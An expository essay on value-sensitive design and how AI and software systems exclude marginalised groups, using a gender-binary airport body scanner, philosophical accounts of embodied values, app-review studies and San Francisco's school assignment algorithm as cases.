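# Value-sensitive design of AI systems and the exclusion of marginalised groups

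## Background to value-sensitive design and machine learning

Value-sensitive design (VSD) is a method for taking human values into account throughout the development of a technology. An incident at an American airport illustrates the problems it is meant to address. In June 2017 Sasha Costanza-Chock, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), went through airport security in Detroit on the way home from a conference. Costanza-Chock is transgender and non-binary, and uses the pronouns they and them. To run the body scanner, an officer had to press one of two buttons, which MIT News describes as blue for "boy" and pink for "girl". The software then compared the shape of the traveller's body with a statistical norm for the chosen sex and highlighted any differences. Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* explains why neither button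 works for them. If the officer presses male, the software highlights Costanza-Chock's chest. If the officer presses female, it highlights their groin, as happened in Detroit. A highlight leads to a search by hand, for which the rules require a male or female officer to match the traveller, so Costanza-Chock again had to be classed as one or the other, this time in front of a queue of onlookers.

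The machine had worked as designed, but its makers had provided only two options, and this traveller fitted neither. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States, also explains in its guidance page for travellers, *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*, that officers chose the button by judging how a person presented. In June 2023 TSA introduced an algorithm that needs no such input, and TSA reports that false alarms fell by half. That figure is an average over all passengers, so it doesn't show how much transgender travellers in particular gained. Still, the change makes it hard to argue that the screening had needed the buttons.

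Designers who use value-sensitive design (VSD) try to find out whose values a system affects before they build it. Researchers in machine learning, where software learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, study how a system comes to serve some groups badly. Both face the practical problem of how to turn a value, such as respect for a person's identity, into something an engineer can build and check, and who gets to choose that value.

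### Where the method came from

Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn began the work that became VSD around 1990, in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace its roots to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and Kahn analysed human agency and responsibility in computer systems and called for evidence on people's moral psychology. The name first appeared in a 1996 magazine article by Friedman, and an edited book followed in 1997. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where the three set up a laboratory for the method.

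Value-sensitive design emerged when it did largely because the personal computer and the web were bringing computing out of universities and large firms and into people's homes. Several research communities already cared about values. Computer ethics was made up mostly of philosophers, and social informatics mostly of social scientists who studied systems already in use. Neither field gave engineers much guidance on what to build. Participatory design, which developed in Scandinavia alongside strong trade unions, shaped systems by involving workers in their design, but it focused on the workplace, as did research on software for office collaboration. Friedman and her colleagues wanted an approach that would work for any technology and any value, and that designers would use from the start of a project.

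The proponents of value-sensitive design (VSD) considered calling it value-based or value-centred design, but both names seemed to imply that values would override every other technical consideration, so they chose the more modest "sensitive". VSD is used alongside ordinary engineering practice and does not tie designers to one ethical theory. Its working definition of a value is what people consider important in life, with an emphasis on ethics, and its proponents offer a list of thirteen common values as a starting point.

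Two other approaches overlap heavily with value-sensitive design (VSD). "Design for values" is a broader label associated with the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, who led the effort to bring VSD into European work on responsible innovation. "Value-based engineering" goes back to Sarah Spiekermann, who built elements of VSD into a conventional stage-by-stage process for developing software.

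### Three kinds of investigation

A value-sensitive design project combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In a conceptual investigation, designers analyse who the system will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study people using interviews, surveys, experiments or any other social science method. In a technical investigation, they examine how the technology's existing features help or hinder a value, or they build new features to support one.

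The standard example concerns cookies, small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser and that companies can use to track people. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning cite figures from 2000 to show why consent to cookies was a problem. Of the websites that collected identifying information, 59% neither told users nor asked for their consent, while 88% of users wanted sites to ask.

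Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and others began by breaking informed consent into five criteria, drawing on the ethics of medical and psychological research. "Informed" requires disclosure (accurate information about likely benefits and harms) and comprehension (the person understands it). "Consent" requires voluntariness, competence and agreement (a clear opportunity to say yes or no and to withdraw later).

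The team used those criteria to review how the two main browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, had changed from 1995 to 1999. Users had gained more ways to see and refuse cookies. But the default setting was still to accept every cookie without notifying the user, and any information the browsers gave about a cookie left out the potential harms and benefits of accepting it. Internet Explorer users who wanted to refuse third-party cookies had to do so one at a time. The team then modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. Their version listed each new cookie in a sidebar, with third-party cookies in red and the rest in green, and clicking an entry opened a tool for managing it.

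In the empirical part of the work, the team tried out the design and then revised the definition of consent on which it was based. People who face constant requests for consent stop reading them and agree or refuse by rote, even when the stakes are high, so the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. Friedman and colleagues regard this back-and-forth between definition and testing as the core of the method, and Friedman and Hendry add that a project can begin with any of the three investigations.

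They call the cookie project a proof of concept, which seems right. It shows that careful work on an abstract value can lead to particular sidebars and default settings. A single project can't establish whether teams that use VSD build better software than teams that don't.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Much of the conceptual work is listing the people a system affects. Direct stakeholders use the system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by its use without using it themselves. The usual example is a hospital records system. Doctors, nurses and insurers use it, and designers have often built for them while giving too little thought to patients, whose privacy is at risk even though they may never use the system.

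The distinction has changed what researchers study. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues tested whether a large screen with a live view of a public plaza could stand in for a window in an office without one. Besides the office workers, the experiment involved people crossing the plaza, whose images appeared on the screen without their knowledge, so the team surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30 more. More women than men objected to such cameras, whether one person or millions were watching, a difference that a study of the office workers alone would have missed.

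"Stakeholder" describes a role, so the same person can be a direct stakeholder in one situation and an indirect one in another. A police officer who drives a patrol car with a video camera is a direct stakeholder on duty, but an indirect one if a colleague's camera films her on an evening walk. The officer who operated the scanner at the Detroit checkpoint was a direct stakeholder, whereas Costanza-Chock, whom it scanned, was an indirect one. Designers who consulted only the scanner's users would have spoken only to security staff. VSD gives designers a reason to consider indirect stakeholders too, though it has no settled rule for whose interests should win when the two groups disagree.

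### How developers make an AI model

Friedman and her colleagues first developed VSD on software whose behaviour programmers write out explicitly. In machine learning, developers supply examples, and an algorithm uses them to produce a model, essentially a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. Values can enter such a model without anyone writing them in. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, describe how researchers have tried to add values deliberately, either by writing them as rules or constraints or by having the system infer them from records of human choices. They argue that neither approach is enough, because someone still has to find out what matters in a particular domain and to the people affected. VSD was designed for this kind of inquiry.

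A value-sensitive inquiry could make a difference at several points in a model's development. In rough order, developers choose categories, collect, filter and label data, train the model, tune it to people's preferences, evaluate it and deploy it. They often return to earlier steps, and not every model goes through every step.

The categories developers choose determine what a model can output. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) cites Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's point that developers make this choice subjectively and can disadvantage whole populations by it. For example, the scanner had only male and female norms, and more data would not have added a third button for the officer to press.

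The training data for a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, are mostly texts from the web. Nobody could read them all, so developers rely on filters. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), which documents a model named Soofi S, describes how the makers of early web collections applied rules of thumb to noisy pages, removed duplicates and balanced their sources. The criteria become stricter later in the process. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, explains that its developers kept a dataset for the later stages of training only if its licence allowed reuse and its makers had documented how they collected it. They then judged quality partly by who had published the data and whether a human or a machine had written them. These criteria are sensible and none of them mentions a social group, but outsiders can seldom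 see what a filter removed. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* notes that many developers release a finished model without the details of their filtering or the sources they rejected. An outsider who suspects that the filters removed a community's writing then has little evidence to examine.

Labelling means attaching the right answer to each example. Labellers, often people paid to do small online tasks, normally have to pick from categories chosen by the developers. Costanza-Chock attributes the scanner's standard for a normal body partly to such workers.

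In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers to reduce its average error on the examples. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of ordinary text, which needs no labels because the text itself contains the answer. Its developers then train it on sample requests paired with good replies, a step called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning.

Preference tuning follows fine-tuning. Raters compare replies to the same request and choose the better one, and the developers adjust the model to produce more replies like the chosen ones. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models for use on people's own devices, the developers also put "chosen" replies into the earlier fine-tuning data, so the same preferences shaped the model at both stages.

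Developers evaluate the model by scoring its answers to test questions. They try to remove anything that overlaps with the test from the training data, since a model trained on the questions would score too high. The main reported result is often a single average. Developers then release the model to users, often with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the company writes and users normally do not see.

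VSD has begun to appear at various points along this path. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026), a study of how AI might help or hinder people who pray, cites a proposal by Zhu and colleagues under which members of the affected community guide critical decisions throughout the process. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), researchers showed people the contents of system prompts and asked them to pick up to five of VSD's thirteen values that mattered most for a given topic. In *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked 17 early-career AI researchers to match the VSD values to the advice in a toolkit for AI developers, and found that the toolkit's values closely matched VSD's. With so few participants, nearly all of them students, the study is better evidence of a shared vocabulary than of any change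 in what developers do.

### Gender minorities as the main case

A person's gender identity is their own sense of being a man, a woman, both, neither or something else. Transgender people have a gender identity that differs from the sex on their original birth record, and cisgender people have one that matches it. Non-binary people are not, or not only, men or women. Many, but not all, also describe themselves as transgender. "Gender minorities" covers transgender and non-binary people. To misgender someone is to refer to or classify them as a gender they do not identify with, for instance by calling a transgender woman "he". Some non-binary people use "they", as Costanza-Chock does, and others use a neopronoun, a newer third-person pronoun such as xe or ze.

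Gender minorities are a good test of value-sensitive design partly because they are few, so a developer who looks only at a system's average accuracy can easily miss its failures on them. If one person in 200 were transgender or non-binary (a hypothetical figure), a system that failed all of them and nobody else would still be right 99.5% of the time.

Marginalised people are also often missing from the records. A form that offers only "male" and "female" records a non-binary person as one or the other, and nobody who later works with the data can tell. Sometimes officials do this on purpose. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project describes a 2025 cable that told US consular officers to select male or female for visa applicants whose documents say "X" or "unspecified". In February 2025, seven transgender and non-binary US citizens sued over the government's wider policy of using markers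 that reflect sex at birth.

People, including governments, also disagree about the categories themselves. By 2022 the TSA had added another gender option to the application form for its faster screening programme. In February 2025 it changed course to comply with an executive order by President Donald Trump, which declares that there are two sexes, male and female, and that neither can change. Searches by hand are now based on the biological sex of both traveller and officer, according to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, whose report WSB-TV carried. Costanza-Chock would say that the scanner in Detroit lacked a category, but someone who accepts the order's premise would not. A design team can't resolve this disagreement by looking up the correct list of genders, because the answer depends on whom it asks.

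## What a human value is and how a computer system can carry one

People who write about values disagree over whether what a design team counts as a value should depend on whom it asks. Value-sensitive design (VSD) defines a value as whatever people consider important in life, so the natural way to find out people's values is to ask them. Some philosophers use the word only for what there is good reason to consider important, and in that sense a whole population can be mistaken about values. It also sounds odd to say that a scanner or a web form has values, and even people who agree that design affects how different groups fare disagree about whether software can carry them. Their answers affect who is responsible when a system excludes people unintentionally.

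### What people hold important

Friedman and colleagues use "value" in the sense in which people find value in their children, friendship, morning tea, nice manners and clean air. They set aside the economic sense, in which the value of a computer might be two thousand dollars. The two senses are easy to mix up in software because there is a field called value-based software engineering. Shahin, Hussain and colleagues (2021) point out in *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* that this field deals chiefly with economic value. A product can do well by the field's standards and still violate its users' privacy.

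The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Applying across situations distinguishes values from preferences, norms and requirements. In chatbot tuning, a preference is a choice between particular options, such as one reply over another. It doesn't reveal which value, if any, lay behind the choice, because a rater might pick a reply for being more honest or for being shorter. A norm is a rule for how to act in a certain kind of situation, such as referring to others by the pronouns they use. A requirement is more specific still, and an engineer can check whether a system meets it. An example is that the sign-up form must let users enter a pronoun and change it later. That norm and that requirement could both come from the value of respect, and designers can record such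 links in a diagram called a value hierarchy.

VSD counts preferences as values more readily than Schwartz does. Friedman and colleagues include even a taste for certain colours on a screen as a personal value, though they give most attention to values with moral weight. They are less willing to count usability, meaning how easy a system is to learn and operate. They use an example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, who imagined a system that catches benefit fraud by asking unemployed people many personal questions and looking for inconsistencies. The system might be very easy to use, but some people would still object to it on grounds of privacy.

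### The VSD list

To help designers notice which values are at stake, Friedman and colleagues provide thirteen of them, with working definitions.

| Value | What it means |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | People's physical, material and psychological well-being |
| Ownership and property | A right to possess something, use it, manage it, earn money from it and leave it to others |
| Privacy | A claim or right to decide what others may learn about oneself |
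| Freedom from bias | The absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups |
| Universal usability | Everyone's being able to use information technology successfully |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can show goodwill, feel vulnerable and experience betrayal |
| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act in ways one thinks will serve one's goals |
| Informed consent | Agreement that is both informed and voluntary, from someone competent to give it |
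| Accountability | Being able to trace an action to the person or institution responsible |
| Courtesy | Politeness and consideration |
| Identity | People's understanding of who they are over time, including what changes |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Meeting present needs from ecosystems without compromising future generations |

The definitions matter because teams can use the same word for different things. An American report on computer security used "trust" for systems that perform as expected, but Friedman and colleagues treat trust as a relationship between people. A team that followed the report would test for reliability and might never ask whether users have reason to believe in the company's goodwill.

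Friedman and colleagues warn that the values on their list overlap and that the list is incomplete, omitting respect, compassion and friendship, among many others. Leaving out respect makes the list a little awkward to apply to misgendering, which many people would see first as a failure of respect. Among the listed values, courtesy comes close, but identity is probably the best fit. Its definition allows for change over time, which matters to anyone whose name, pronouns or documents have changed.

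### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz derived ten values from three requirements that he takes to be universal: individuals' biological needs, the demands of coordinated social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. He arranged the values in a circle. In order, they are universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to), tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion), conformity (not upsetting others or breaking social expectations), security (safety and stability), power (status and control), achievement (success by social standards), hedonism (pleasure), stimulation (novelty and excitement) and self-direction (independent thought and action).

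Values near each other on the circle are compatible. Someone who pursues personal success often gains status too. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Power and achievement concern one's own interests, so they oppose universalism and benevolence, which concern other people's. Self-direction and stimulation oppose security, conformity and tradition, because people who want change and people who want order often obstruct each other. Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-interest.

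Schwartz measures these values by asking people to rate specific items, such as equality or pleasure, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Shahin and colleagues describe the theory as 58 values in ten groups. The original survey had 56 items. Schwartz later dropped one and added two, so there are now 57 in use, or 58 counting the dropped one.

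The overall pattern has held up well. Shahin and colleagues report that researchers have tested it in 82 countries. When local researchers in 18 countries added items they thought were missing, the analysis found no eleventh value. The boundaries between the ten are less certain. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz explain in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* that researchers had trouble telling the ten apart statistically in early tests of a short questionnaire used in the European Social Survey. There is also no agreement on how many values there are. Other well-known models range from Geert Hofstede's four cultural dimensions to Milton Rokeach's 36 values.

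The circle is useful to designers mainly as a warning about trade-offs. Schwartz describes an experiment in which 90 students in Israel completed his survey and then divided money with an unnamed partner. Cooperating meant giving up a little so that the partner received as much as possible. Of the students who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated. In every other group, between 35% and 43% did, so a high rating for benevolence wasn't enough if the student also rated power highly. The experiment was small and can't show that values caused the behaviour, but designers face similar conflicts. An online service that lets people change their names freely supports self-direction, but its fraud team may object on security grounds. Friedman and colleagues advise treating most such conflicts as constraints on the design, not as either/or choices.

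### What there is reason to value

Surveys can establish what people value, but not whether they are right to value it. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, therefore defines something as valuable if there are normative reasons to value it. Normative reasons are considerations that actually count in favour of an attitude or action, whether or not anyone acts on them. On this definition, people can value things that are not valuable, sometimes knowingly, and can fail to value things that are. Van de Poel also uses this framework to separate values, which concern whether things are good or bad, from norms and duties, which concern whether actions are right or wrong.

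The choice of definition matters a good deal for minorities. In 2002–3 the European Social Survey asked more than 35,000 people whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz found that people who gave priority to tradition and conformity were less likely to agree, and those who gave priority to universalism or hedonism were more likely to. The question wasn't about transgender people, and the answers are more than two decades old. Still, a developer who asks members of the public what matters to them should expect to find sincere values on both sides of an argument about a minority's freedom. All of these are values by Friedman's definition, but van de Poel would also ask whether tradition is a good reason to limit how somebody else lives.

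VSD is closer to van de Poel's view than its definition of values suggests. According to a Public Sphere Project page on the method, its proponents maintain that values such as human dignity, justice and welfare have moral standing whether or not a particular person or group upholds them. A designer who agrees can't drop fairness just because a client's customers don't care about it. VSD defines values by people's attitudes but holds that some values apply even to people who don't share those attitudes, and these two positions are in slight tension.

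Friedman and colleagues also make the factual claim that certain values are universal, though cultures express them differently. Inuit families living in an igloo, for example, had conventions that protected some privacy without separate rooms. The more abstractly one describes a value, the more universal it looks. Perhaps nearly everyone wants others to recognise who they are, but that description is too abstract to settle whether a form needs a third option for gender.

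### Intended, embodied and realised value

Van de Poel distinguishes intended value, which designers aim at, from realised value, which results in practice, and argues that neither reliably shows which value the product itself carries. Designers may aim at a patient's well-being but still build a bad pacemaker. One fatal crash doesn't prove that a self-driving car is unsafe, because freak conditions or misuse may have caused it.

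A reason to value a product has to come from the product. Good intentions are a reason to think well of the designers, and a lucky outcome is a reason to be relieved, but neither is a reason to value the product. Philosophers call the difficulty of telling such reasons apart the "wrong kind of reasons" problem. For example, someone who promises to give a vase to a friend has a reason to keep it from being stolen, but that reason comes from the promise, not from the vase.

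Embodied value is the value that a design supports when people use it properly. Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, give the condition for it. An artefact x embodies a value V if

1. its designers designed x for V,
2. in appropriate circumstances, the designed properties of x can achieve V or contribute to it, and
3. they can do so because the designers designed x for V.

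The standard example is a sea dike, which embodies safety because engineers design it to protect people from floods and it does. A bread knife can kill someone, but it does not embody killing because its makers designed it to cut bread. The bad pacemaker meets the first clause but fails the second. Under the third clause, a garden wall that happens to hold back a flood does not embody safety, because nobody built it for that purpose.

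An AI system is more complicated than a dike, because it consists of software, people and the rules they follow, and no one designs the whole at once. Van de Poel says such a system embodies a value if it promotes that value because of parts that people designed for that purpose, even if its other parts don't share the value. He adds that software that learns can lose a value its makers gave it. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that picked up habits of speech from other Twitter users, and internet trolls got it to post racist messages in less than a day. Van de Poel argues that because of such cases, designers must keep monitoring and redesigning a system after its release.

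*About VSD*, a page from the laboratory of VSD's founders, divides values slightly differently, into designers' values, values that a technology explicitly supports, and stakeholders' values. For example, the makers of UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a city might grow, chose to support fairness, accountability and democracy explicitly. They then let stakeholders pick the measures that mattered to them, such as how walkable neighbourhoods are or how much room businesses have to expand. A system can thus support democracy by accommodating values that its designers may not share.

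### Exclusion that nobody intended

Suppose the makers of the Detroit airport scanner wanted to find weapons and never thought about transgender travellers. The officer used the scanner correctly, so misuse doesn't explain why it flagged Costanza-Chock.

On Kroes and van de Poel's view, which philosophers call the intentional account, the scanner does not embody fairness. It fails the first clause if its makers never designed it for fairness. If they aimed at fairness but pictured only cisgender travellers, it fails the second, as the pacemaker does. The scanner does not embody hostility to transgender people either, because nobody designed it for that. Van de Poel accepts the same result for recommender systems, which companies build to serve their customers but which can steadily steer people towards views they already hold. He would say that such a system fails to embody certain good values,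 not that it embodies bad ones.

Requiring intentions may seem too lenient. Van de Poel defends the requirement by arguing that without it, every artefact would embody all the harm anyone could do with it, so bread knives would embody killing. But one could drop intentions and still count only what happens during proper use. Bread knives would then not embody killing, because stabbing someone is not their proper use, but the scanner would embody exclusion, because it excluded people while being used properly.

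Van de Poel argues that when a system causes harm systematically, its designers and users eventually acquire an obligation to redesign it. It is no longer enough that they don't intend the harm, and they have to aim at the opposite value. TSA's 2023 algorithm, which removed the buttons, is at least the kind of change he has in mind. But the obligation arises only after people have been harmed for some time, and when the group is small, those in charge may take a long time to notice. VSD sets a higher standard, because designers who list everyone a scanner will be used on have a chance to find the problem before they build the scanner. One can also blame careless designers without claiming that their product embodies hostility, just as one can blame a negligent driver who meant no harm.

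The intentional account is harder to defend when two designs are identical. A form from 1985 might offer only "male" and "female" because the clerk who wrote it had never heard of non-binary people. A form from 2025 might have the same two boxes because its author deliberately removed a third. Both forms give a non-binary applicant the same choice, but on the intentional account they may embody different values, and nobody could tell by examining them.

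### Affordances

The philosopher Michael Klenk raises a general objection: if embodied values depend on designers' intentions, outsiders usually can't know which values a technology embodies, because they usually can't observe those intentions. That would be a serious drawback for anyone who wants to audit an AI system, since hundreds of people with different aims may have worked on it.

Klenk also objects that, on the intentional account, embodied values could never change, because nobody can change what the designers intended. Van de Poel replies that an artefact is a physical thing together with a plan for using it. On this view, users who work out a new use and teach it to others have in effect redesigned the artefact, and it can come to embody a new value. This reply works only where somebody redesigns the artefact. If more of the people who fill in the 1985 form come to describe themselves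 as non-binary, the form suits its users less well than before, even though nobody has redesigned it.

Values also change over time. In *Value Change and Technological Design*, van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, including Van de Poel, criticise design methods for tending to treat values as settled once a team has identified them. Their example is sustainability, which was not always a relevant value in the design of energy technology.

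Klenk's alternative relies on affordances, which are the possibilities for action that an object offers to someone in particular surroundings. The shape of a kitchen knife, for instance, makes it easy for a cook to grip and chop with. Klenk argues that an artefact embodies a value because it makes certain actions more likely in the circumstances and there is reason to value that. He keeps the idea that values depend on reasons but drops the designers' intentions. Both forms are therefore equivalent in his account, because both prevent a non-binary applicant from giving a true answer.

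This means a team can test for unintended exclusion. Designers are then responsible for problems they could have found by watching people use the system, including the people most likely to have trouble with it. A trial with cisgender volunteers would have shown only that the scanner lets travellers through quickly. Because affordances depend on the surroundings, an organisation should check a system again when installing it somewhere new.

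The bread knife is still a difficulty because it does make stabbing easier. A defender of Klenk could reply that it makes slicing bread much more likely and murder barely more likely. It is harder to say where an affordance is located. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, follows Klenk in moving from designed properties to possibilities for action, but puts more weight on people's concerns, which influence the possibilities they see. The philosopher Bas de Boer stresses people's way of life. A fencing champion and a university professor, for example, may see different uses in the same table. If they are right, saying that the value is in the object is at best a simplification.

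In value-sensitive design, Friedman and colleagues hold that a technology's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, while actual use depends on people's goals. A screwdriver is good for turning screws and can also pry things open or dig up weeds, but it works poorly as a pillow. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail helps an organisation hold its staff to account and makes privacy difficult, whatever its makers intended.

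### Neutrality and co-production

Some philosophers, such as Joseph Pitt, deny that artefacts can carry values. They hold that technology is neutral and that values come only from what people do with it. Knives seem to support this view, since the same knife can prepare a meal or wound someone. Kroes and van de Poel reply that the knife is a special case. Its function is to cut, and one can describe that without mentioning any ultimate value that cutting might serve. But a dike's function is to protect people from floods, which one can hardly describe without mentioning safety.

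If technology is neutral, only people can be responsible for exclusion. This view has some appeal because it stops a company from blaming "the algorithm", but it risks putting the blame on whoever was closest to the incident. The officer in Detroit had only two buttons to choose from, and neither was right for Costanza-Chock. A consistent defender of neutrality can also blame the people who designed, bought and approved the scanner, since they made choices too. The disagreement with van de Poel and Klenk is then mostly about how to describe the scanner, and much less about what anyone should do.

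A different challenge comes from science and technology studies, the social study of how research and technology develop. Scholars in this field, including Sheila Jasanoff, use the term "co-production" to mean that technology and society continually shape each other. Those who apply the idea to AI reject the view that a value is a fixed thing engineers insert into code. A programmer may let 0 stand for male and 1 for female, but the numbers have that meaning only because people agree on it, and whether there should be a 2 is not a question about code. People also disagree about what a value requires. Some companies think they respect privacy if customers accept a long policy without reading it, while privacy activists call this a sham.

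Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system, is one test case. Many Israelis associate it with protecting lives, while its opponents may see it as a tool of domination. When Hamas adopts tactics that get rockets past it, the system no longer protects people as it did, even though its code has not changed. This raises the question of whether it has lost the value it embodied. Van de Poel could answer that the appropriate circumstances no longer hold. His critics would say that people attribute values to a system because of its effects on things they care about, and that the value was never in the code. The two positions are closer than they sound, because van de Poel also counts people and rules as parts of an AI system.

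Co-production is most convincing where no single party caused the exclusion. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied an advertisement for jobs in science and technology that was explicitly meant to be gender-neutral. A social network showed it to fewer women than men, which could happen without anyone involved having a view about women in science. The network auctioned each advertising slot, taking into account the bids and the chance that the user would click. Other advertisers bid heavily to reach young women, whom they valued as customers, so showing them the job advertisement cost more.

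That system's code contains no rule against women, and better code might not be enough to fix the problem. The network's managers wanted advertising to be cheap for their customers, and the advertisers based their bids partly on ideas about what young women buy. Both groups contributed to the result, but if everyone shares the responsibility, each can leave it to the others. It therefore helps to ask who can change the outcome. Here the network can, because it writes the rules of the auction.

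## How software comes to conflict with its users' values

Supporters of value-based design think that unintended exclusion, as with the job advertisement, is common, and they explain it in much the same way. Their explanation covers value violations in general, meaning cases in which software acts against something that its users or others affected hold important. As an argument, it runs:

1. Every design choice favours some values over others.
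2. If nobody states which values matter, the software will reflect those of the people who build it and pay for it.
3. Those people's priorities differ from the priorities of many people the software affects.
4. So conflicts between software and people's values are systematic, and they fall hardest on people who had no part in the design.

"Systematic" means that the conflicts follow a pattern. Much of the evidence comes from researchers at Monash University, who sort values using Schwartz's ten categories and 58 items.

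### Complaints about apps

Design choices favour some values over others. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, give the example of a team building a system to detect a disease. To miss as few cases as possible, the team has to accept more false alarms, so whatever it chooses, it has decided which mistake is worse. It is less clear how often such choices upset users.

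In *A First Look at Human Values-Violation in App Reviews*, Obie, Hussain and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate how many of 22,119 reviews of 12 popular apps reported a violation of users' values. They compiled a dictionary of keywords for 50 of Schwartz's items, and their program flagged a review if the keywords for an item made up at least 5% of its words and its tone was negative or neutral. It flagged 5,851 reviews, or 26.5%. The researchers also labelled 709 reviews by hand to check the program. In this set, about 69% of the flagged reviews did report a violation, and the program caught 83% of the violations. If those error rates hold for all the reviews, the true share is nearer 22%.

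A bigger problem is what the researchers counted as a violation. They classified one user's failure to work out how to delete notes as a violation of curiosity, and a Minecraft player's complaint about a bug involving tamed parrots as a violation of obedience. Helpfulness, pleasure and curiosity account for more than half of the violations, and many of the examples are ordinary complaints about software that works badly. Others are more serious. A disabled driver who could not walk far wrote that a parking app had failed to find any parking at a hospital. Other people found they had signed up for a subscription without realising it and could not cancel.

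The 26.5% figure therefore does not measure how often apps violate their users' values. It does show that people's complaints about apps go well beyond privacy and security, and that some of these complaints result from a decision somebody made.

### Values nobody writes down

Obie and colleagues argue that if a team never agrees on whose values matter, the engineers' own values will probably get into the product by accident. They cite Winter, Forshaw and Ferrario, who measured the values of 12 software engineers and found three typical rankings. One put commercial success above honesty towards colleagues and high-quality software. The study is very small, and it doesn't show whether the engineers' values end up in their code.

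There is better evidence that software engineers leave most values unstated, at least in their research. *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (Perera, Mougouei et al., 2019) classified 1,350 papers from leading journals and conferences between 2015 and 2018. Two raters judged each paper by its title, abstract and keywords. They found 216 papers (16%) directly relevant to human values and 1,105 (82%) not relevant, and could not agree on the other 29. Security was by far the most common category, with 80 papers, while 35 of the 58 value items had none.

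The 16% figure depends heavily on the definition of relevance. In a pilot study, the raters noticed that they could call almost any paper relevant to helpfulness or wisdom, since all research is supposed to help somebody or add to knowledge. They therefore counted a paper only if its main contribution was to define, refine, measure, deliver or validate a value in software. A paper on finding bugs in hospital software would probably not count, even if it helped patients. The review also left out journals in human-computer interaction, where researchers had studied values for decades. Still, an engineer who wanted a tested way of building for a value such as social justice would have found little help in the main software engineering publications.

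The raters also tended to classify privacy as part of security, whereas Schwartz classifies it as part of self-direction. A team that thinks of privacy as security will try to keep intruders out of its database, but may never ask whether a transgender user wants the company itself to store their former name.

Developers sometimes notice value problems in each other's work. Krishtul, Shahin and colleagues (2022), in *Human Values Violations in Stack Overflow*, read 2,000 comments on a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In 315 of them, the commenter raised a concern that a post violated a human value. One warned that spammers could use the suggested code to email thousands of people. Such comments tended to come quickly, and the original posters were usually receptive, but they rarely edited their posts, so programmers who copy code without reading the comments would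 still copy the problem. About 76% of the criticised posts received no negative votes, but voters lose some reputation on the site when they vote against an answer, so the lack of votes doesn't prove that readers were indifferent.

### Stated values in San Francisco's schools

Stating the values a system is meant to serve may help, but it does not guarantee that the system will achieve them. In 2011 the San Francisco Unified School District introduced a system for assigning children to schools, with the stated aims of reversing racial isolation, giving pupils equitable access to opportunities and being transparent at every stage. In December 2018 the district's Board of Education found that segregation had increased, and voted to replace the system.

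Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, used VSD to investigate what went wrong. Families ranked any number of schools across the city. Elementary schools gave priority to siblings of current pupils, then to children from the areas whose schools had the lowest test scores. The district then ran a variant of the Top Trading Cycles algorithm. In its basic form, the algorithm links each child to their favourite school that still has places, and each school to the child with the highest priority there. Wherever the links form a closed loop, every child in the loop gets the school they are linked to. The algorithm removes those children and places, then repeats the process with the rest. In theory, a family can't gain by misreporting its preferences.

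The priority for underserved children worked very well by the algorithm's own standard. Among the 4,594 children who applied for kindergarten in 2017, 96% of those with this priority got their first choice, compared with 58% of the others. But the children with priority enrolled in schools where, on average, 45% of third-grade pupils met the state's standard in English, versus 57% in the schools where the other children enrolled.

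Priority in school assignment helps a family only if it knows about a good school and can get there. One parent without a car, whose child had special needs, described being offered a school three blocks uphill. Families with the priority ranked 5.5 schools on average, compared with 11.6 for other families. Robertson and colleagues note that the shorter lists could reflect confidence in getting a top choice as well as a lack of time to research schools. Families' preferences were already divided by race and income, so an algorithm that satisfies them very well will produce divided schools. The system was meant to promote equity, but in practice it came closer to promoting individual choice.

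This case suggests that builders can share people's values and still fail them by misunderstanding their circumstances. The district's values overlapped substantially with those of the parents in the study, so a clash of priorities can't be the whole explanation. The designers also wrongly assumed that every family had the time, transport and information to choose freely.

The researchers interviewed only 13 parents, and every household that answered their demographic questions included someone with a university degree. Low-income, Black and Hispanic families, whose experiences matter most here, were underrepresented. The way the algorithm works makes it easy to see why it didn't prevent a rise in segregation after 2011, but the rise doesn't prove that the algorithm caused it.

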